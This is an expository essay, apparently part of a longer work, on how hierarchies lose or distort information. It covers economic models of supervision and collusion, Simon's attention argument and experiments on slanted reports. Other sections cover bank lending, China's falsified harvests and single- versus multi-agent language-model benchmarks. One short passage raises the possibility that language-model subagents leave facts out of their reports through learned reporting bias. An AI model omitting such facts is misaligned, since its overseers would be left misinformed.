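The owner can hire supervisors, who would also rather do nothing. But the owner can check on them at random too, and if their wages and chance of being checked are the same as the workers', they will work as much as the workers do. Suppose the owner has ten workers, who each work 90% of the week. A full week's work is worth 100, so each worker produces 90. Each is paid 60, so the owner's profit is 10 × (90 − 60) = 300.

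The owner now promotes one of the ten to supervisor. Since the new supervisor also works only 90% of the week, the owner assigns them nine new workers instead of ten, which keeps the chance of a check the same. The nine bring in 9 × 30 = 270, and the firm loses the 90 that the promoted worker used to produce, so profit rises by 180. Promoting all ten raises profit from 300 to 2,100. The owner can then do the same with the 90 new workers, and so on. As long as an owner earns more by supervising than by doing a worker's job, shirking does not limit the firm's size.

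The supervisors' laziness causes some loss, because each team has nine workers instead of ten. But it does not make those nine work any less, so the loss does not grow from tier to tier as it does in Williamson's formula.

The result depends on workers being unable to predict when they will be watched. Calvo and Wellisz also considered workers who know when someone is watching and work only then. Each hour of supervision produces one hour of work, so keeping ten workers busy for 90% of the week takes nine weeks of supervision every week. The supervisors also work only while someone watches them, so each tier needs as much supervision as the one below it, up to the owner, who has only one week to give. In this case the firm can't grow without the workers doing less and less.

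The limit on firm size disappears again if the firm can make some unannounced checks, because one supervisor can then keep several people working. In a 1996 paper, Datta assumed that nobody could observe supervision directly, so owners judged supervisors by their workers' output. In 1999, Tsumagari let supervisors with overlapping areas check each other's reports. Both still found no limit under plausible conditions.

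Yingyi Qian restored the limit in 1994 by making output depend on the effort of every tier multiplied together. If people at each tier work 90% of the time, a firm with three tiers of employees gets 73% of its potential output, and one with ten gets 35%. Even then, the limit appears only when nobody can work all the time. If people can only choose between working all the time and not at all, it vanishes, because the owner will make sure everyone works all the time.

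Mookherjee objects that Qian never explains the multiplication, since the model gives no reason why a supervisor's effort should matter apart from its effect on how hard subordinates work. One possible reason is that a careless supervisor writes a confused brief and so wastes the effort of everyone below. But a hardworking supervisor can also write a confused brief, and the problem would then lie in the message, as Williamson had argued.

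### Supervisors who keep quiet

Calvo and Wellisz assumed that supervisors report their findings honestly. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, dropped that assumption and argued that a three-tier hierarchy differs from a two-tier one because the supervisor and the worker can team up against the person at the top.

In one example, an engineer samples the pieces a worker makes and tells the owner how many are faulty. The owner never sees the pieces, and the engineer can forge the results. An engineer on a fixed salary has no reason to lie unless the worker can secretly do the engineer favors in return for a good report. If the worker can, and the owner has no other sign of quality, the owner gains nothing by hiring the engineer.

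Tirole changed the rules for the version published in 1986, in which the supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it. Suppose a crew repairs pumps at sites that are either easy or difficult, and only the crew knows which. On an easy site the crew could slack off and blame the conditions, so the director has to offer extra pay to get its full effort. A supervisor who proves that the site is easy saves the director that money. The crew would therefore give the supervisor part of the extra pay to hide the proof. Proof that a site is difficult helps the crew, so the supervisor always passes it on.

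As a result, the reports lean in one direction even though every statement in them is true. Suppose half the sites are easy and the supervisor finds proof of the conditions at 60% of sites. An honest supervisor would report 30% of sites as easy and 30% as difficult, and nothing about the other 40%. A supervisor who sides with the crew reports 30% as difficult and nothing about the other 70%. A director who knows that the supervisor withholds proof of easy conditions can infer that five in seven of the unreported sites are easy, while a director who doesn't will still think that each is equally likely to be easy or difficult.

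The director can also pay the supervisor to be honest. In Tirole's solution, the supervisor earns a bonus for proving that a site is easy, and the director cuts the crew's extra pay so that the crew has less to offer the supervisor. The supervisor then reports everything, but the director still loses out if the supervisor dislikes risk. The crew has less reason to work hard, and the supervisor wants compensation for a bonus that depends on whether any proof turns up. If the supervisor doesn't mind risk, the director loses nothing.

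Later work makes the problem look more manageable. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, studied supervisors who monitor workers' effort and found that collusion costs the director nothing extra if supervisors can hide evidence but not forge it. Baliga, in *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information*, showed that hiring a supervisor can benefit the director even when nobody can verify the supervisor's reports.

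For evidence of such alliances, Tirole relied partly on the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who had studied an accounting office in Paris and the state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found it very hard to get information about workshops from their foremen, who mostly sided with the workers. In return, workers with a sympathetic foreman made less trouble and blamed people higher up when things went wrong, but they rarely gave the foreman money. Tirole thought that such arrangements become stronger the longer people work together. Workers also know roughly what the foreman has seen, so unlike the director, they can tell whether the foreman has kept quiet.

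Tirole called some of this evidence casual, and it does not show how often foremen hide things. Counting false reports would not settle the question either, because a director who expects a biased answer may stop asking. Tirole noticed this about foremen, whose superiors rarely ask them to assess their own workers. Divided interests then keep information from superiors even though no one has distorted a message.

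### What common aims would remove

If this view is right, people who want the same thing, or who gain by telling the truth, should distort their messages much less. Downs drew this conclusion and thought it explained why bureaus prefer to recruit people who already share their goals. In a report for the research organization RAND, Stockfisch similarly argued that the US Department of Defense could not improve its information until its managers took account of people's incentives to produce it.

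The repair deadlines show how much shared aims can achieve. The table gives the director's typical error in days, calculated as before. In one column the manager can report any number of days, and in the other only "short" or "long". If the director and manager want the same deadline and the manager can use only those two words, they will split the repairs at 50 days instead of 30.

| | Room for any number | Room for two words |
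|---|---|---|
| Manager wants the same deadline as the director | 0 | 14.4 |
| Manager wants ten extra days | 17.6 | 17.6 |

Giving the manager and director common aims removes the whole error when the manager can report any number, but less than a fifth of it when the manager can use only two words. While their aims differ, allowing a more precise report does not help, because the director still could not believe it. So the prediction that common aims will remove most of the distortion holds only if the manager can report what happened in enough detail.

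Tullock and Downs would probably have accepted that limit. In Tullock's game of whispers, the message gets distorted even if no player is selfish. Downs assumed that officials have limited time and can absorb limited information, and noted in a passage cited in Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* that an official can hear from fewer people as messages get longer. Econlib makes the same point about experts whose opinions pass through several layers of management. They have to choose what to leave out of a summary and replace technical terms with plainer, less exact ones, even when nobody has anything to gain.

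Tullock's and Downs's account implies that a language-model subagent, which has no career to protect, will mention the locked gate whenever its report has room. If subagents still leave out such things when they have plenty of room, learned reporting bias becomes a more likely explanation.

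## The view that condensing at each tier is worth what it loses

If all 100 workers at a larger water company wrote a page of honest notes every day, and every manager forwarded the notes untouched, the director would receive 100 pages a day and might have time to read ten. Nothing would be missing from the reports, but the director would have a nine in ten chance of not reading the page that mentioned the locked gate.

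Herbert Simon made this argument in a 1971 essay. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) quotes its best-known line, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." *Information and Attention* reproduces the essay's rule for designers that a new unit saves attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out, or "listens and thinks more than it speaks". Simon thought designers usually asked first what information a unit would supply, when they should first ask how much it could keep away from everyone else.

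A manager who reads ten pages and writes one passes this test, while a manager who forwards all ten with a page of comments gives the director more to read. If every manager condenses ten pages into one, nobody has to read more than ten, even if the company grows to 1,000 workers and adds a tier. The director gets less detail about each pump but hears something about all of them, which may be better than full detail about a tenth of them.

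Language-model agents face a similar choice when their history outgrows the context window. The simplest software cuts off the oldest text. Zhu and colleagues point out that this keeps recent text rather than relevant text, so an instruction from the start of the session is among the first things lost. A summary can also lose that instruction, but it has a chance of keeping it.

### Conclusions without their evidence

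In their 1958 book *Organizations*, March and Simon described a kind of condensing they called uncertainty absorption, in which someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes it on without the evidence or the doubt behind it. For example, a worker listens to a pump, looks at its seals and writes "sound". Nobody higher up needs to know what a healthy seal looks like, and the people who plan repairs and buy parts can all use the same report.

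The danger of condensing is that nobody higher up can tell how sure the worker was. Suppose the worker is 95% sure about each of the 37 pumps marked as sound. It is reasonable to call any one of them sound, but if the chances of error are independent, the probability that all 37 are sound is 0.95^37, or about 15%. Even if nobody has lied, a manager who writes that all the pumps are sound is probably wrong.

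Limited attention explains more of this mistake than lack of room does, since "95% sure of each" takes only four words. A director who receives ten reports, each with its own doubts, has to work out which doubts matter, and the company hired managers partly to do that work.

Even a well-designed short report is likely to be vague about unusual events. In *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, a survey of economic work on limited attention, Garicano and Prat (2011) describe a 2007 model of a team whose members can learn only a few words for telling each other about events. The listener takes longer to work out what happened when the word is vaguer, so the best vocabulary has precise words for common events and vague ones for rare events.

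For example, suppose repairs take between 0 and 100 days, a repair's likelihood is proportional to its length, and the manager has only the words "short" and "long". In this model the best dividing point is 61 days, so "short" covers 61% of the range but only 37% of the repairs. On the same principle, the locked gate might end up under "other issues". But the model counts only the listener's time. Rare events that can flood a town should have more precise words than their frequency alone would justify.

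### Summarizing in parallel

Economists have also worked out how much time condensing saves. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treated managers as processors of limited capacity and judged a hierarchy by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to reach a decision. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* explains that delay matters because one person with enough time could do almost any calculation a group can, so a group's main advantage is speed.

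*Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) gives the example of finding the largest of eight numbers. Suppose eight sites report water levels of 3, 7, 8, 3, 9, 2, 3 and 1. One person needs seven comparisons, one after another. If four people compare a pair each, they get 7, 8, 9 and 3 in one round. A second round leaves 8 and 9, and a third leaves 9. The group also makes seven comparisons but finishes in three rounds. For n numbers it needs log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so a thousand sites would take ten rounds instead of 999.

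This leaves out the time people spend reading each other's results. In Radner's model, reading a summary takes as long as reading one original item. Garicano and Prat compare three ways of handling a batch of four items:

| Arrangement | Periods to finish a batch | Total work | Periods before the next batch can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads all four | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two people read two each, then one reads the other's summary | 3 | 5 | 3 |
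| Two people read two each, and a third reads both summaries | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Radner looked for the shortest delay, which favors the second arrangement. There, the person at the top also reads original items instead of sitting idle until the summary arrives. The third arrangement, in which the boss reads only summaries, looks more like an ordinary company. It comes from a 1994 model by Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont, in which new batches keep arriving and the firm wants to process as many as possible. This arrangement takes the most work per batch but finishes one every two periods.

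Adding a tier can make information fresher at the bottom of a hierarchy but staler at the top. Van Zandt gives formulas for an office that divides a resource among many sites, where each addition or multiplication takes one period. With 64 sites and no tier in between, the office works from figures that are ten periods old. If eight regional offices each look after eight sites, they can divide their shares using figures only seven periods old. But the central office, which divides the resource among the regions, then uses figures that are 14 periods old. The total work rises from 193 operations to 225. Stale figures do more harm when conditions change faster, so the best size for the firm falls.

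These models show how much time summaries save, but they assume a task in which summaries lose nothing. The largest of the regional maximums is always the largest number overall. Sums can also be combined this way, but medians can't. For example, the groups (1, 2, 9), (1, 3, 9) and (7, 8, 9) have medians of 2, 3 and 8. The median of those medians is 3, while the median of all nine numbers is 7. A director who knows only that the highest level is 9 also can't work out how many sites are above 5.

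Whether a summary is good enough therefore depends on the question it has to answer. The answers to "Would any pump fail in a flood?" are easy to condense, because one "yes" from any worker settles the question. But a worker who never heard about the flood can't give that answer, so the director can safely rely on a one-line report only if the workers know the reason for the inspection.

### Passing up only the hard cases

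A manager doesn't have to summarize everything. In Luis Garicano's 2000 model, workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest to a manager who has learned to solve the rarer ones. Learning to solve a rare problem would waste the time of a single worker who may never meet it, but it is worthwhile for a manager who can help a whole team. Garicano and Prat quote Alfred Sloan, the head of General Motors, who said in 1924 that routine details "never get up to us."

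If a worker can solve a share F of problems, and hearing about one of the others costs the manager h times as long as a job takes, the manager can support

n = 1/[h(1 − F)]

workers. With F at 80% and h at one half, that makes ten workers. If they learn to solve 90% of their problems, the manager can support twenty.

Garicano's rule works better for the locked gate than a one-line summary does, because a worker who can't open the gate passes the problem up to someone who can. But the rule depends on people recognizing what they can't handle, and the worker didn't know that the height of the motors mattered.

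### Catching mistakes

Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz showed that an extra tier can correct errors, whereas in Williamson's formula it can only lose information. In their model, people screen proposals and sometimes misjudge them. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) compares a hierarchy, in which two screeners must both approve a proposal, with a polyarchy, in which either can approve it alone. If each screener approves a proposal with probability p, the hierarchy approves it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). The table shows the results when each screener approves 80% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones.

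| | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Bad share of approvals, if half of all proposals are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screener | 80% | 30% | 27% |
| Hierarchy of two | 64% | 9% | 12% |
| Polyarchy of two | 96% | 51% | 35% |

Out of 100 good and 100 bad proposals, the second screener in the hierarchy rejects 16 good ones and 21 bad ones. This second screening is worthwhile if a good proposal gains less than about 1.3 times what a bad one loses. Above that ratio, the polyarchy does best. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, found the conditions that favor polyarchies more plausible. They also expected middle managers to send up more proposals when more superiors would recheck them, but Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, found that managers sent up fewer in steeper hierarchies.

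It is hard to eliminate errors by adding more screeners. In *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, Sah (1991) discusses a theorem that fully reliable systems can be made of unreliable parts, but notes that this takes an infinite number of them.

The improvement in the table also requires the second screener to read the proposal and make independent mistakes. A superior who sees only a subordinate's favorable summary, and trusts it, will approve everything the subordinate approved, which returns the figures to 80% and 30%. So a single handover can't easily both save the superior from reading the evidence and provide a proper second opinion on it.

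Waites's writing system has a second checking agent that judges the argument without seeing the sources, because a checker who knows them may find it hard to judge the text on its own. Both checkers must approve a document, and successful documents took an average of 4.3 rounds of drafting and checking. That is a lot of processing for a system meant to save attention, but each finished document cost only about 29 cents.

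Tiers can also limit how much work a mistake destroys. Sobel (1992), in *How to Count to One Thousand*, imagines someone counting 1,000 dollar bills who has to start over after losing count. If the person loses count at 1% of steps, Sobel's formula gives an expected 2.3 million steps to finish. If the person counts stacks of ten, then groups of ten stacks, and finally the ten groups, the expected number is about 1,170, because each slip spoils only one stack or group.

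Sobel assumes that people notice their mistakes, and says that dividing the task may not help if they don't. An agent that loses a constraint while summarizing its own history doesn't notice, and Zhu and colleagues add that it can't recover the constraint once the original history is gone. Keeping the full record would at least let someone go back to it.

### The argument for a single reader

Information theory offers a general argument against adding tiers. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply it to language models. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can see, and M the messages that several agents write from C. Mutual information, written I(Y;C), measures how much C reduces uncertainty about Y. A standard theorem called the data processing inequality then states that

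I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M).

Suppose one of four pumps has failed, and each is equally likely to be the one. A log that identifies the failed pump provides two bits of information, enough to choose among four options. A message that narrows the fault to the two northern pumps provides one bit, so someone with only the message will name the right pump half the time. A message that included the pump's number would be as informative as the log, but no message written from the log can provide more information about which pump failed than the log itself.

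Tran and Kiela extend this from information to decisions. Anyone who has C could write the same messages and then decide as their reader would, so the lowest achievable error rate is no higher with C than with M. Economists use similar reasoning about teams whose members all want the same thing. Garicano and Prat explain that giving a member more accurate information can't hurt such a team, because the member could always carry on as before.

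Simon would have objected that ignoring information also takes attention. The theorem compares the best possible use of the full record with the best possible use of a summary, but a tired director with 100 pages to read will fall far short of using them as well as possible.

### One agent against several

Tran and Kiela also tested the prediction by comparing one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require a model to connect several facts. All had the same limit on thinking tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces while reasoning before it answers. Most earlier comparisons had let teams do more reasoning, so a team could win by working longer. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions. In the sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps, each agent passes its result to the next, and a final agent combines the results.

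| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Best of the five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% |

Tran and Kiela set aside the first row because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens on, the single agent had the highest average, but with 10,000 tokens the best team was only 0.3 percentage points behind. Results also varied by model, and on the harder questions the strongest one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better as a pair of debaters than alone.

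At 10,000 tokens, the two team designs that split the question into parts scored 38.7% and 39.9%, while the three that let several agents tackle the whole question scored between 42.0% and 42.3%. Handing over partial results may have lost information, but a bad plan for splitting the question could also explain the lower scores.

Tran and Kiela looked more closely at one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the harder questions. The single agent was right and the sequential team wrong on 124 of them, while the reverse happened on 72. In 23 of the 124 cases, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. In the other 101, the team never wrote the correct answer, so most of these failures began before the final summary. The single agent also dropped a correct answer from its reasoning in nine of the 72 cases it lost.

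### When the single agent falls behind

Tran and Kiela acknowledge that a real model doesn't use everything in its context equally well. It effectively takes in a degraded version of C, and the theorem does not guarantee that this version contains more information than a good set of messages. To test this, they damaged the text given to one model by replacing some of it with random words or blanks. The single agent was still ahead when they replaced 30% of the text, but the sequential team won at 70%.

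But few real agents receive text in which most of the words are random. Of two other tests, one deleted words and the other added irrelevant sentences on a similar subject. The single agent stayed ahead in both, though its lead was small after the heaviest deletions and narrower with irrelevant sentences than with clean text. The test with irrelevant sentences is closest to the overloaded director's problem, but a few distracting sentences are much easier to cope with than a nearly full context window. The experiment therefore shows that messages can work better than a badly damaged record, but not that ordinary clutter does enough damage to give them that advantage.

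The theorem also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside C. That assumption often fails when subagents do research. If ten subagents each read ten documents, and a single agent has room for only ten in total, the subagents' reports can include facts the single agent would never have seen. Tran and Kiela's experiments could not show this advantage because they left out tools such as web search.

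Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestra-o1*, defend teams on different grounds. Their orchestrator sends images, sound, video and text to subagents with suitable tools. The paper proves that the orchestrator's evidence contains more information about the answer than the evidence of a single agent that processes everything itself. The proof assumes that the subagents extract at least as much as the single agent from every kind of input and more from at least one. It also assumes that the single agent's evidence is no more informative than its separate parts taken together, and that the orchestrator loses nothing relevant when it combines the subagents' reports.

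This is consistent with the data processing inequality. Both systems start from the same inputs, and a perfect reader of those inputs would do at least as well as either. The proof is about imperfect readers, and it assumes that combining is lossless, which leaves out the loss that critics of tiers worry about.

The system's test results are stronger evidence. On a set of questions that mix text, images, audio and video, it scored 72.8%, against 53.9% for a single agent with the same main model and tools. The comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting up the work, because a team allowed up to ten rounds of delegation and 30 steps per subagent can do far more computation than one agent. AOrchestra, an earlier orchestration system, scored 40.0% with the same main model, so an orchestrator does not guarantee success.

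Teams can also save time, as in Radner's model. Zhang and colleagues point out that subagents working in parallel take as long as the slowest one, plus the time needed to coordinate them. If three tasks take ten, six and four minutes, running them in parallel saves time as long as coordination takes less than ten minutes.

Builders of multi-agent systems disagree more about whether to use them than about why they do well. According to Tran and Kiela, Anthropic argued in a June 2025 post about its own multi-agent research system that much of the apparent advantage comes from extra computation. A developer who accepts this may still want a team of agents if the answer is valuable enough to justify the extra computation and the material is too long for one context window. But setting up a team doesn't ensure that its members share the work. Zhu and colleagues describe developers who set up an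 orchestrator and then find that it does most of the reasoning itself.

Better models may weaken the case for teams. Tran and Kiela cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that, with equal computation, teams mostly benefit weaker models and harder tasks, and the benefits can turn into losses as models improve. A 1991 economic model by John Geanakoplos and Paul Milgrom, which Garicano and Prat describe, has a similar result for managers. A firm wants few managers if they are very bad at their jobs, because they aren't worth their wages, and few if they are very good, because a handful can find all the savings there are. It wants many only if their ability is middling.

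## What studies of human organizations show about the cause

Researchers have tested whether people distort reports only when they benefit from it. Some varied who received a message, and others studied organizations whose reports they could later compare with better evidence.

### Bad news and the boss

In 1974, Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts published three laboratory experiments testing which facts people pass on. They varied whether a message went up, down or sideways in a simulated organization, and how much the sender trusted the receiver. Senders favored good news when writing to a superior, and held back more from a receiver they did not trust. O'Reilly's 1978 laboratory and field studies had similar results, and also considered the superior's power over the sender.

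Limited space can't explain why direction mattered, since describing a worn seal takes as many words to a colleague as to a boss. The role of trust is harder to interpret outside the laboratory. Workers may hide bad news because they distrust the boss, or the two may have been misleading each other for years. *Why Do Subordinates Lie To Their Superiors?* (Hubbell, 2000) describes a 1986 study in which Fulk and Mani found that subordinates withheld and distorted more information when their superiors withheld information from them. Some upward distortion may therefore be a response to superiors withholding information.

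For *Critical upward feedback in organisations*, Tourish surveyed 146 staff of a health care organization, interviewed 15 people at length and held six focus groups. Staff rarely gave informal feedback to their superiors, and what they did give was too positive. Senior managers overestimated how much feedback they received, would not accept that it might be distorted, and discouraged criticism. These findings are close to what Downs expected, but they come from a single organization and rely largely on what people said about their own workplace.

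A laboratory game can better isolate the sender's interests. In theory, a sender who can prove the facts should reveal even fairly bad ones, because a sensible receiver will take silence to mean something worse. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested this with pairs of players and found that senders revealed favorable information but withheld less favorable information, as the supervisors do in Tirole's model.

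### Leaning toward the listener

People also hold back bad news that has nothing to do with them. In an experiment by Rosen and Tesser, participants overheard a phone message asking someone else to call home about very good or very bad news. Nearly all of them told the person about the call, but they were more likely to mention what kind of news it was if it was good.

Manis, Cornell and Moore (1974), in *Transmission of Attitude-Relevant Information Through a Communication Chain*, studied whether people also slant a whole summary for a stranger who has no power over them. They recruited 96 female students, all in favor of legalizing marijuana. Each sat alone in a booth and heard a neutral talk on the subject. Her supposed partner in another booth was a tape recording, which claimed either to favor or to oppose legalization. After the talk, the recording complained that noise had drowned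 it out, and the experimenter asked the student to summarize the talk for her partner.

Judges who heard only the summaries then estimated the original speaker's position. When students summarized the talk immediately, the partner's opinion made no clear difference. Other students first listened to talks on unrelated subjects for about 6 or 12 minutes, and the longer the delay, the more their summaries leaned toward the partner's view.

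Yet when Manis and colleagues counted the arguments for and against legalization in each summary, they found no difference between the two audiences. The slant must have come from wording or emphasis, so checking the summaries for missing arguments would not have revealed it.

Manis and colleagues suspected that people learn to soften unwelcome messages because listeners blame the messenger. In a second experiment, 24 supporters of legalization listened to recorded summaries and rated the speakers. Although the experimenters made clear that the speakers were relaying someone else's message, the listeners found them more likable, intelligent and mature when the message supported legalization. The listeners also did not consistently allow for the speaker's own views when they judged what the original message had been.

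If students slanted their summaries in order to be liked, they should have slanted them more for a partner they wanted to impress. In a third experiment, another 96 students read a note predicting that they would either like or dislike their partner. After 23 minutes, their summaries favored the partner's view as before, but no more when the note predicted they would like the partner than when it predicted they would not. The notes only weakly affected how much the students liked their partners, so this result does not rule out a wish to please.

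Better evidence against that explanation comes from a questionnaire in which the students also told the experimenter, in private, what they thought the original speaker believed. In the third experiment, these answers leaned slightly toward the partner's view. Manis and colleagues had found no such effect in the first experiment, but they report a clearer one in two further studies. Students who gave slanted answers in private were probably not being tactful, and may have sincerely misremembered the talk, as Bartlett's participants did with their stories.

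### Ideas that stop with the manager

Reitzig and Maciejovsky found a kind of silence that is harder to classify. They studied a European consumer goods company that in 2006 invited all of its employees, about 50,000 people, to suggest improvements to its products and processes. A middle manager read each idea and decided both whether to pursue it locally with colleagues of the same rank and whether to send it to superiors to consider for wider use. If the manager decided against both, nobody checked the idea again.

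The data cover 9,765 of these assessments. Reitzig and Maciejovsky scored how steep each business unit's hierarchy was by counting the subdivisions in every layer and giving higher layers more weight. They estimate that adding one manager at a unit's second-highest level would lead managers below to send about 10% fewer ideas up the hierarchy. Steepness had no visible effect on how many ideas managers kept for local use, so those in steep units were not simply harsher judges.

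However, the managers came from only three business units, so the study effectively compares three hierarchies. Reitzig and Maciejovsky controlled for the units' size and for differences between ideas and managers, but some other difference between the units could still explain the results.

The finding contradicts Sah and Stiglitz's prediction about rechecking. Reitzig and Maciejovsky considered two psychological explanations. Managers may fear criticism for sending up a bad idea, or they may lose interest because they have little control over what happens to an idea after they send it up.

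They compared these explanations in an experiment with 60 students. In each round, a student received ten ideas, half of them good, and could check six precisely. The student then sent any number of the ideas to one or two superiors, played by a computer. Everyone shared the organization's profit, which fell whenever it rejected a good idea or adopted a bad one. After 20 rounds, some students carried on as before. Others began to pay a fine of 400 for each bad idea they sent up, which represented fear of criticism. The rest began to pay a fee of 200 for every idea they sent up, good or bad, which represented lack of control.

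| Cost to the student | Change in ideas sent up per round when there was a second superior |
|---|---|
| None | +0.1 (not statistically significant) |
| 400 for each bad idea | −0.1 |
| 200 for every idea | −2.0 |

Reitzig and Maciejovsky conclude that lack of control is a far stronger deterrent than fear. But the fee could deter students without making them feel powerless. It represented the time a manager spends answering superiors' questions about an idea, and the experimenters set both fees and fines so that students would earn more by sending fewer ideas up a taller hierarchy. The amounts also differed, so a student who sent up four good ideas and one bad one would pay 400 in fines or 1,000 in fees. The experiment shows that people send up fewer ideas when each one makes work for them, but it does not show that powerlessness matters more than fear in a real office.

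It also suggests why a second superior makes such a difference. The first superior pays the fee too, so has little reason to send an idea further. A student who expects the first superior not to pass an idea on gains nothing by paying to send it.

Williamson's theory does not cover these results, because nothing garbled the ideas; the managers read them and held them back. The results also don't quite match Tullock's and Downs's accounts, since the students shared in the profit, and Reitzig and Maciejovsky found no sign that the company's managers had much to gain by acting selfishly. The managers did stand to lose time. A manager who cares more about free time than about the company's profit will hold back too many ideas, but even a perfectly loyal manager should hold back an idea that would take up more time than it is worth.

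### What a distant banker can use

Someone at a bank who receives a complete report may still be unable to use all of it. *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use* (Liberti and Mian, 2009) examined the files on all 424 corporate borrowers of a multinational bank's Argentine business in 1998. For each firm, a loan officer collected objective information, such as profits and debts from audited accounts, and also recorded their own judgment as grades from 1 to 7 for qualities such as the professionalism of the firm's managers.

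The loan officer approved about a quarter of the loans. The rest went to one of four higher levels, depending on written rules about factors such as loan size and maturity. Officers could not choose which cases to send up, and Liberti and Mian compared firms whose information came from the same officer, so differences between officers could not explain the results.

At the three highest levels, the amount of credit a firm received depended more on its accounts and less on the loan officer's judgment. An advantage of a tenth of a standard deviation on the objective score brought roughly 8% more credit there than at the two lowest levels, while the same advantage on the subjective score brought roughly 7% less.

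The change came suddenly, between the second and third levels. Approvers at the second level always worked in the same branch as the loan officer, while those at the fourth and fifth never did. At the third level, 17 of the 54 loans had an approver in the same branch and 37 had one elsewhere. The third-level approvers in the same branch relied much more on the loan officer's judgment than those of the same rank elsewhere.

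Liberti and Mian consider three explanations. A distant approver may not know what a particular officer means by a 5 for professionalism. Officers may put less effort into judgments that someone far away will overrule. Or officers may slant their grades, leading approvers to discount them. They think this third explanation is unlikely to be the main one, because the officers' judgments lost no weight at the second level, even though someone other than the officer made the decision there too. They also found that distance mattered less for officers with at least seven years at the bank, whom senior staff had probably come to know. Both results fit the first explanation well, but they may also fit the second, since an officer might work harder on a judgment for a colleague at the next desk.

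Losing this information may not have harmed the bank. Liberti and Mian found no systematic difference in later defaults or profits between firms approved at high and low levels, though Argentina's economic crisis a few years later makes such comparisons unreliable. The files also left out applicants the bank had rejected.

### False harvests

Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China rapidly, began in 1958. The famine that followed killed between 16 and 30 million people. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016, preliminary draft) argues that false reports about the harvest helped prolong the famine.

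Mao had promoted enthusiasts and punished officials who urged caution, so local leaders competed to announce implausibly high yields. Between July and September 1958, the highest claimed rice yield rose from 3,275 to 60,437 jin per mu, or about 450 metric tons per hectare. Fan and colleagues list 22 provinces that reported their grain output for that year, and all of them exaggerated it, by between 13% (Jilin) and 308% (Shandong). Careless copying should have made some of the figures too low.

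The officials still knew the truth. The national statistics bureau relied on local offices, which answered to local leaders. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised the provincial offices to report whatever figures those leaders wanted but to keep the real ones in case the central government asked for them later.

The leaders in Beijing knew that the reports were inflated and tried to correct for it. In November 1958, the vice premier in charge of agriculture estimated the harvest at 425 million tons after allowing for exaggeration, and guaranteed at least 375 million. The actual harvest was about 200 million tons. Unlike the director in Crawford and Sobel's model, the leaders did not know how biased the reports were, and Fan and colleagues suspect that Mao's own wishful thinking made the correction too small. The government believed that China had more grain than it needed, so it reduced the area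 sown with grain. It also exported 4.16 million tons in 1959. The famine killed about four million people that year and about ten million more in 1960.

It is harder to establish who knew about the famine and when, so Fan and colleagues inferred it from what officials did with the grain. The central government decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials could sell some of what they had collected back to the villages. By 1959, officials in the provinces with the worst famine were already selling more back, so they evidently knew that people were starving. The central government did not take less grain from those provinces until 1961, although it had helped provinces hit by floods in 1954 and 1956.

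This method assumes that leaders who knew about the famine would have tried to relieve it. The historian Frank Dikötter rejects that assumption in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, arguing that Mao received many reports of the famine and still demanded more grain. In *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, Zhou (2016) also concludes from Chinese state archives that the campaign's failure was soon evident and that people deliberately ignored it. If they are right, honest reports might not have saved many lives.

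*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* offers a third explanation, attributing the famine to a planning system that could not easily collect new information or respond to it. Even honest and humane officials might have made the same mistakes in such a system. Fan and colleagues reply that the government usually took less grain from provinces whose harvests fell, and failed to do so only in 1959 and 1960. The evidence that officials falsified their reports is strong, but researchers still dispute how much the false reports delayed relief.

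### Rangers who followed policy

Staff who work far from headquarters can still follow its policy. *The Forest Ranger* (1960), by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman, examined five ranger districts of the US Forest Service. The rangers worked far from Washington, in varied conditions, and dealt every day with local people who wanted to use the forests in their own ways. Kaufman saw many reasons why the rangers might depart from national policy, but found that they mostly followed it.

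The Forest Service recruited people with forestry backgrounds, trained them in its methods and promoted from within. It transferred rangers often, which kept them from becoming too attached to one community. Many rangers came to share the agency's goals, so they made the decisions their superiors would have made, without waiting for orders. This supports Downs's point about recruitment.

But the agency Kaufman studied combined shared aims with other controls. It gave rangers detailed manuals, required them to keep work diaries and sent inspectors to check on them. A ranger might have followed policy out of conviction, because the manual was clear, or because an inspector was coming. Kaufman studied only five districts of one unusually cohesive agency, so he could not separate these reasons. He also worried that people who had learned to think alike might be slow to accept new ideas.

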